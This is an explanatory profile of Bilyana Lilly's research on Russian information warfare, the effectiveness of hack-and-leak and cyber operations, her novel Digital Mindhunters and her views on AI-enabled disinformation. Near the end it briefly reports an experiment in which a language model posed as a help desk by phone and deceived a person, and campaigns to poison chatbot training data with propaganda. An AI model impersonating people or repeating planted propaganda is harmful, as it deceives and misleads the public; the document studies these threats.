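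Disinformation campaigns can also use countermeasures as material. Before Bulgaria's parliamentary election of 19 April 2026, the foreign ministry set up a temporary body to coordinate the response to disinformation. The next day, at the government's request, the European Commission activated a system through which regulators and large online platforms cooperate against interference. Kremlin-aligned networks then presented both steps as EU meddling in the election, according to DFRLab's *Kremlin-aligned actors targeted Bulgarian vote with EU interference claims* (2026). EDMO's *Defending the Vote*, a threat assessment for Bulgaria's 2026 elections, describes a deeply embedded domestic network that amplifies Russian messages, much as sympathetic groups had amplified the French leak.

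### From Estonia to Iran

In September 2024, two years after the book, Lilly told Perry Carpenter on a podcast from The CyberWire that Russians were the "classic teachers" of influence operations against other states. She said the combination of disinformation, propaganda and hack-and-leak operations started in Estonia in 2007, and its largest Western case was the 2016 US election. Iran and China, she said, then learned from the Russian example.

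The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes the 2007 attacks on Estonian infrastructure as denial-of-service attacks, so they were closer to the Bulgarian case than to the DNC hack. Lilly's 2020 article mentions Estonia as an example of economic pressure. Both Estonia and the United States faced several kinds of pressure at once.

Iran is her best example of imitation. In 2024, Iranian hackers tried a hack-and-leak operation that she found very similar to Russia's in 2016. They sent the material to several newspapers, which chose not to publish it once they realised it came from an Iranian state actor. Lilly credits journalists who now check their sources more carefully and work with the FBI, and thinks the United States was much better prepared than in 2016. This partly supports her recommendation on reporting standards, although editors may also have found the documents dull. China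 is a weaker example, because Lilly says it tries to shape American opinion on Taiwan and other issues but doesn't describe a Chinese hack-and-leak operation.

The Russians were also changing their methods. Lilly said they had used a company in Tennessee to pass off state media narratives as American, because people had become better at recognising Russian outlets. In December 2024 she gave the example of Voice of Europe, a website in Prague that channelled Russian money to far-right politicians. These changes make CHAOS harder to apply to recent elections. A daily count of Sputnik articles was a reasonable measure of Russian propaganda in 2016, but it would miss most of what goes through a front company, so researchers would first have to find the fronts.

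### What exposed cases can show

All of Lilly's cases are campaigns that were discovered and attributed to Russia, and they are among the most consequential ones. This makes it hard to answer the first part of her question, about the conditions under which Russia attacks. Suppose, as an invented example, that all seven elections had a leading candidate who was hostile to Moscow. Those cases alone would not show how likely Russia was to attack an election with such a candidate. If another 50 elections in the same years also had one and Russia left them alone, it would have attacked only 7 of 57, or about 12%. Calculating that figure requires studying the elections that Russia did not attack.

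Some kinds of operation are also more likely to be exposed than others. The Foreign Policy Research Institute observed that Russian operations are often visible by design, so the record is probably more complete for Russia than for China. But it still lacks the operations that stayed secret, which may follow different patterns. If an intelligence service steals a political party's emails and keeps them for later use, there is no leak to investigate. The Jackson School of International Studies at the University of Washington also calls the motives behind Russian actions abroad often opaque, which makes it risky to infer an aim from what the hackers did.

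A Russian operation may not always result from a single decision. Sherman, writing for the Atlantic Council, finds more competition than cooperation among the Russian security agencies. Hackers from military intelligence and from the SVR, the foreign intelligence service, both broke into the DNC in 2016, and it is unclear whether either knew about the other. Lilly says that Putin personally ordered the campaign against the 2016 US election. Both accounts can be right if Putin set the goal and the agencies competed to meet it. In that case, rivalry would explain some of the choices of target and method, and a shared doctrine would explain fewer of them.

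The cases are much better evidence on Lilly's other questions. Once an attack is known, a detailed timeline can show what the hackers took, when it appeared and how state media used it. Comparing known attacks can also suggest why Russia chose a leak in one country and a flood of traffic in another, which is closer to the publisher's wording of her question.

Predictions are another way to test the framework. The day before the 2020 US election, Lilly wrote that Russian media would probably dispute the legitimacy of the result if Joe Biden won. This was a fairly safe prediction because, as she noted, such stories were already appearing. Giving the probability of a Russian hack for each of a list of upcoming European elections would be a more demanding test.

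### Whether the operations work

Sixteen months after his online conversation with Lilly, Wilde (2024) argued in *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach* that Russian cyber pressure on civilians had achieved very little. The paper is about the war in Ukraine and is not a reply to the book, but its argument applies to Lilly's question about effectiveness.

Wilde borrows a distinction from nuclear strategy. Counterforce attacks hit an enemy's armed forces, while countervalue attacks hit what its society depends on, such as electricity and banking. Most Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine have been countervalue, meant to wear down the public and its leaders. Wilde compares them to the bombing of cities. The political scientist Robert Pape studied more than 30 air campaigns and found that hurting civilians hardly ever forces a government to give in, because it makes people angry rather than afraid.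 Ukrainians reacted the same way, and the attacks also brought them much Western technical help. Estonia became a centre of international cybersecurity cooperation after 2007.

Wilde also cites surveys in the United States, Britain and Israel, in which cyberattacks on civilian targets provoked more anger than anxiety and didn't reduce voters' trust in the state's ability to protect them. Even a successful attack can leave the attacker worse off. In late 2023, Russian military intelligence gave up its long-standing access to the network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, to knock the service offline, but the company restored it within days. Maness and Valeriano draw a similar conclusion about Russian methods more broadly in *Modern Hybrid Warfare*, according to Small Wars Journal's *Book Review* (2026). They expect cyberattacks, information warfare and economic pressure to be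 permanent features of conflict, but find that none has been decisive.

Lilly's cases offer a partial answer. People whose power goes out know that someone has attacked them and can blame the attacker, but people who read a candidate's stolen emails may blame the candidate. The comparison with bombing therefore fits the Bulgarian and Estonian attacks better than it fits the DNC leak. Wilde's definition of a cyberattack covers disruption, destruction and manipulation but explicitly excludes espionage, which is how a hack-and-leak operation begins. In Lilly's account, Russia also has a more modest goal than surrender. It wants a divided public that distrusts its own institutions, and it can make progress towards that even if its preferred candidate loses.

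But this answer makes failure hard to recognise. If Le Pen had won, the operation would have looked like a success. Although she lost, it can still be called one on the grounds that the stories about stolen ballots sowed distrust. CHAOS can't show whether the operation worked, because it measures how much propaganda Russia put out, not its effect on readers. Measuring that effect would take surveys of trust before and after a campaign, preferably comparing people who saw the material with similar people who didn't.

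Lilly and Wilde agree more on how to respond. Wilde wants governments to focus more on helping societies absorb and recover from attacks, and less on deterring them. He quotes the cyberwar specialist Martin Libicki, who also endorsed Lilly's book, on how much a cyberattack's effect depends on the system it hits. Lilly's comparison of France and the United States suggests that the same is true of leaks.

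### Reviews

Published reviews were mostly favourable. The *Journal of Cyber Policy* reviewer praised the book's disciplined method and called its proof of Russian attacks the most compelling the reviewer had seen. The reviewer particularly liked that Lilly firmly blames Russia when journalists and intelligence agencies often hedge. This firmness is a strength where the evidence is good, as it is for the DNC hack, but in 2020 Lilly herself was more careful about the French leak.

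*Diplomatic Courier* found the case studies detailed and nuanced, and said the book "both demands and rewards close reading". *The Real World Consequences of Putin’s Propaganda*, the magazine's later review of another book, credited Lilly with covering the cyber part of the subject and other authors with covering its history and bureaucracy, but said that an overarching theory of Russian information warfare was still missing.

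## The novel "Digital Mindhunters" and Lilly's views on AI-enabled threats

*Russian Information Warfare* came out less than three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its cases date from years when a convincing fake still took some skill to make. Two years later, Lilly published a spy novel about a race for AI that can change public opinion. Most of her known statements on AI come from two CyberWire podcast interviews about the novel. Perry Carpenter, who had his own book on deepfakes coming out, interviewed her in September 2024, seven weeks before the US presidential election. Brandon Karpf's interview with her appeared in December, a month after the election.

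### From research tool to threat

At RAND, researchers used AI as a tool. Lilly's profile from those years lists machine learning for text analysis among her topics, but no publication shows what she did with it. *Human-machine detection of online-based malign information*, a project by other RAND researchers, illustrates what such methods could do. The team collected tweets from 1.9 million accounts that had debated the 2016 US election and used an algorithm to sort the accounts into communities. Using a database of known Russian trolls, they then applied a model that could tell real supporters of Clinton and Trump from Russians posing as them. They identified 775 trolls, or about one account in 2,450, which would be very hard to do by reading the tweets.

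By late 2022, Lilly was advising executives and officials on AI, among other subjects. She told a technology news site that she had always looked at technology as "a tool of statecraft", first with missiles and then with cyberattacks, and that it could also "erode our minds" (The Recursive's *Bilyana Lilly on How the War in Ukraine Will Affect Cybersecurity*). But she didn't mention AI in her predictions for 2023. She expected more ransomware, more malware that destroys data, and more joint attacks in which one group of hackers wrecks a network and another leaks its contents within 24 hours. She said she was taking a break to write another book, presumably the novel, so AI may have become more important to the plot as she wrote.

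### The novel

The heroine of *Digital Mindhunters* is Riley, an American analyst born in Eastern Europe. At a military conference outside Moscow, she sees high-ranking Russian officers going into a building and tricks her way in after them. She hears them discuss how Russia will use AI and other technologies to change opinion in foreign countries. She also takes something home with her and realises what it is only on the plane. Everyone in the book is seeking an AI technology that can influence what people think, and many governments turn out to be developing one.

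*Digital Mindhunters* is a 300-page thriller that Lilly self-published through BookBaby. Riley has to stop an assassination and deal with a Chinese spy network that steals data and manipulates American voters. The defenders stop the campaign against the election, but one line of Riley's near the end hints at lasting damage.

Lilly took much of this from life. The opening combines her encounter with the soldier at the Russian arms exhibition with the time she got into a Russian military conference she wasn't supposed to attend. She called the conference part "99% true" but wouldn't give Karpf any details. She based Riley largely on herself and nearly every other character on someone she knows, with private jokes that only that person would recognise. She also had in mind women she admires in the field, such as Fiona Hill, a former White House adviser on Russia. The spies and assassins come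 from cases she read about in her research. She joked that for the Chinese plot she "literally just plagiarized" from decades of reporting on Chinese espionage.

The novel's central AI technology has a weaker basis in fact. Lilly didn't name a real system like it, but cited a report by Freedom House, a human rights organisation, which found that about 16 countries had used AI to sow doubt, smear opponents or influence debate. The report is good evidence that governments use AI for propaganda. But the device in the novel is worth killing for because it can reliably change people's minds, and the report doesn't show that any government has a machine that can do that.

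Lilly chose fiction because academic writing had tied her to evidence and trends, and she had many stories left over. She also wanted to reach people outside cybersecurity. She told Karpf that experts discuss foreign governments' strategies in think tanks and in technical language, while the targets are often people who have never heard of those strategies. Foreign propaganda can now be tailored to individual households. Lilly avoids the term "useful idiots" for people who unknowingly spread propaganda, because she thinks almost everyone has clicked on a story they shouldn't have.

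In the novel, Riley's hacker friend gets crucial information with a very simple phishing email. Lilly wanted to show that even people with plenty of security training can fall for one at the wrong moment. Her editor and some friends told her to cut the number of villains, but she kept them all, reasoning that a real hospital may face North Korean ransomware one day and Chinese spies the next. She did act on other criticism. The novel went through about eight drafts, and she says the earlier ones had too much lecturing and too little emotion. She remains interested in this kind of writing and leads a community of intelligence professionals called The Shadow Writers, according to RH-ISAC's *Meet the Speaker*.

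### What AI adds to an old threat

Lilly told Carpenter that AI amplifies an existing threat rather than creating a new kind, because propagandists can produce and spread false material faster, and the material looks so authentic that defenders struggle to catch it. The human eye isn't trained to spot a deepfake (AI-made audio, video or images of something that didn't happen). Carpenter recalled a 2023 study in which people who knew that a set of videos included a deepfake picked it out only about 20% of the time. He also mentioned the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest people gain once the public knows about deepfakes, since they can dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

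Lilly worried most about election day, when false reports of events at polling stations, whether video, audio, pictures or text, could reach the right precinct at the right time and keep people from voting. There had been fake bomb scares at polling sites in Europe, but she said a less shocking story might be enough, such as a message that the polling station had moved to the other side of town. Journalists would also find this harder to notice than a bomb threat, because only a few people would receive the message and it wouldn't look like news.

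She also expected foreign governments to conceal their role by using front companies and paid influencers, which, like AI, can make their material seem more American. The influencers worried her most, because their followers already trust them, and it is hard to explain to the public that a familiar personality is repeating a foreign government's message. By December, US prosecutors had brought charges over Russian money that reached American podcasters, some of whom, Karpf said, earned about $100,000 an episode. This method doesn't depend on AI, and a government that can pay someone with an established audience has less need to create a fake persona.

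Lilly thinks people pay too little attention to how disinformation leads to physical violence. Her example was the false claim that 5G mobile networks cause cancer, autism and Covid, after which people set fire to phone masts in Canada and Britain (more than 75 in Britain, she said). In the novel, a well-meaning activist reads a piece of disinformation and organises a protest that turns violent. The mast fires happened before generative AI was widely available, so they show that disinformation can lead to violence, but not that AI makes violence more likely. AI would make such attacks more likely if the main limit on them were the number of believable false stories, but it would make less difference if the limit were the number of people willing to burn down a mast.

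### The fake Biden call

Lilly also gave the example of a phone call that voters received before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. An American political consultant had commissioned it. Lilly noted that turnout was still high, so the deepfake didn't seem to have had much effect. She hoped that heavy news coverage of deepfakes had made people more resilient.

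High turnout rules out a mass boycott, but it can't show whether the call kept some people at home. If, hypothetically, the call reached 20,000 people, half of whom would otherwise have voted, and it put off one in 20 of that half, it would have prevented 500 votes. In an election with 400,000 voters, that is a drop of about 0.1%, too small to detect among the other things that affect turnout. The New Hampshire call also targeted Democrats, while most of the people who voted that day took part in the Republican primary, where Donald Trump faced a serious challenger. Their enthusiasm is little evidence of how Democrats reacted to a fake Biden.

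A better test would compare the people who got the call with similar voters who didn't. State records show who voted, so researchers could do this if they had a list of the numbers called. This matters for Lilly's forecast, which was about well-timed stories in particular precincts. Losing 500 votes in one town can decide a local race, though the same loss spread across a state rarely changes a result.

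### Education, detection and a central fact-checker

Lilly proposed three remedies. She wants people to learn to pause before believing a scandalous story, though she admitted that experts had been calling for this since at least 2016 and that progress was very slow. She wants to combine this education with software that detects deepfakes, since people can't reliably spot them by eye. And she wants a central fact-checking organisation with a website that everyone knows. When a fake explosion at the Pentagon briefly went viral, for example, people could have gone there to find out whether it was real.

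Carpenter doubted that a central body would work in such a polarised country. He said that good fact-checkers already follow strict rules on sources and corrections, but people whose views they contradict call them biased. Those who rejected the new authority would see anyone who relied on it as brainwashed.

Lilly largely accepted the point. She was still hopeful because of EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's website on Russian disinformation, but conceded that making an American body bipartisan might not be enough. She thought a United Nations body would be too slow and that the United States probably needed a government-sponsored body, or perhaps a nonprofit, to focus on stories spreading inside the country. She said she couldn't think of a better solution. This doesn't really answer Carpenter, since people who distrust the government would have another reason to distrust a fact-checker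 it pays for. A nonprofit would avoid that problem but would have to find money elsewhere, and Lilly said that think tanks with similar projects never have enough funding and can't monitor every story. Companies also track false stories for paying clients, but they have little reason to protect anyone else.

The objection is strongest for politically charged claims and matters less for the kind of story that worried Lilly most. Local election offices already know whether a polling station has moved, and voters of both parties have the same interest in finding the right building. For election day, it might be enough to make sure voters know where to check and the office can answer quickly. A national body would be more useful for something like the Pentagon explosion, where most people wouldn't know whom to ask.

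### The forecasts after the 2024 election

Lilly was right about the target and the timing, but the best-known cases in November 2024 didn't depend on AI. On election day, hoax bomb threats were emailed to polling places in several states, and the FBI said that many appeared to come from Russian email domains. In Georgia, the threats briefly emptied some polling places, which then stayed open later. A few days earlier, US agencies had blamed Russian influence actors for a video in which people acting as Haitian immigrants claimed to be voting illegally in Georgia. When Lilly spoke to Karpf after the election, she didn't return to her forecast about deepfakes and talked mostly about influencers and China. She said China had tried to influence congressional races and had spread a story that an American weather weapon caused the fires in Hawaii.

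Since then, foreign governments have used AI much more. Microsoft found that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had all increased their use of it for fake content and cyberattacks, according to a news clip in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast series *Are We Ready*. The company counted more than 200 cases of AI-made fake content from foreign adversaries in July 2025, more than double the number a year earlier. The count leaves out operations that didn't use AI, so it doesn't show what share of all foreign operations did. Some of the increase may come from better detection. But researchers now treat the use of AI as established. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), from Hybrid CoE, a European centre that studies hybrid threats, examines how China and Russia have built AI into their operations. RUSI's *Russia, AI and the Future of Disinformation Warfare*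 analyses what pro-Russian groups say online about the technology's uses.

One operation closely matches Lilly's prediction that governments would use AI to make their material look authentic. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a Russia-linked group that used ChatGPT to build a fake research institute. The institute had papers, an index and a list of real experts who had never agreed to appear on it, including some from Brandt's own organisation. AI made it easy to produce something that looked like scholarship, but the posts reached few people.

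AI fakes can reach far more people during a crisis, when many are looking for news and there is little reliable footage. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, fact-checkers at BBC Verify found that the three most popular fake videos had more than 100 million views in total. But views only measure exposure. Some viewers will have known that a video was fake, others will have watched it several times, and many will already have held the opinion it supported.

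Propagandists themselves may not know what works. The political scientist Thomas Rid studied leaked internal documents from Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that imitated Western news sites. He told Lawfare that the campaign's biggest boost came from "the West's own anxious coverage of the project". This complicates Lilly's call for more public awareness. Teaching people to check where a story comes from should do little harm, but prominent reports about a campaign that hardly anyone has seen can bring it a larger audience.

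Lilly's forecasts left out a newer method, in which Russian campaigns try to get their stories into the data that AI companies use for training, so that chatbots repeat them. This was one of the subjects of *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), an event at FDD, where Lilly is an adjunct fellow, though she didn't speak at it. In 2024, Carpenter had asked her what the manipulation of training data might mean for influence operations. She replied that a model is only as good as its data, and worried that adversaries could exploit the personal information already online. She then turned to biases of gender, ethnicity and education, which she hoped AI would force people to discuss. A chatbot that repeats propaganda could be a harder problem than a fake website, because users see a direct answer and may never look at the source.

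### Statements since 2024

Lilly's public talks since the novel have mostly been about governments and their motives. In April 2025 she gave a keynote for SANS, a cybersecurity training company, on how Russian national security policy shapes state hacking, with cases of attacks on American organisations (SANS's *Russia and the Cyber Battlefield* (2025)). In a podcast that year with Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, she discussed Russian disinformation and trade tensions caused by China's industrial policy, according to SANS. The published descriptions of the keynote and podcast don't mention AI. Her biography on SC World mentions her advice to boards on AI but doesn't describe it.

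Lilly has no known public statements on AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) or AI-assisted hacking. The closest is her reaction to an experiment by Carpenter, who connected a language model to a synthetic voice, gave it a cover story and had it phone someone while posing as a company's help desk. It kept the person talking for ten minutes, got everything Carpenter wanted and dealt with the question of whether it was really the help desk. Lilly was astonished but didn't say what companies should do about such calls.

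Lilly is not known to have commented on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) or on the danger that humans could lose control of AI. In the novel and both interviews, the danger comes from the governments that use AI. In December 2024 she thought her next novel would most likely be about China, and she was considering a plot about spies who spend decades inside American institutions and technology companies.
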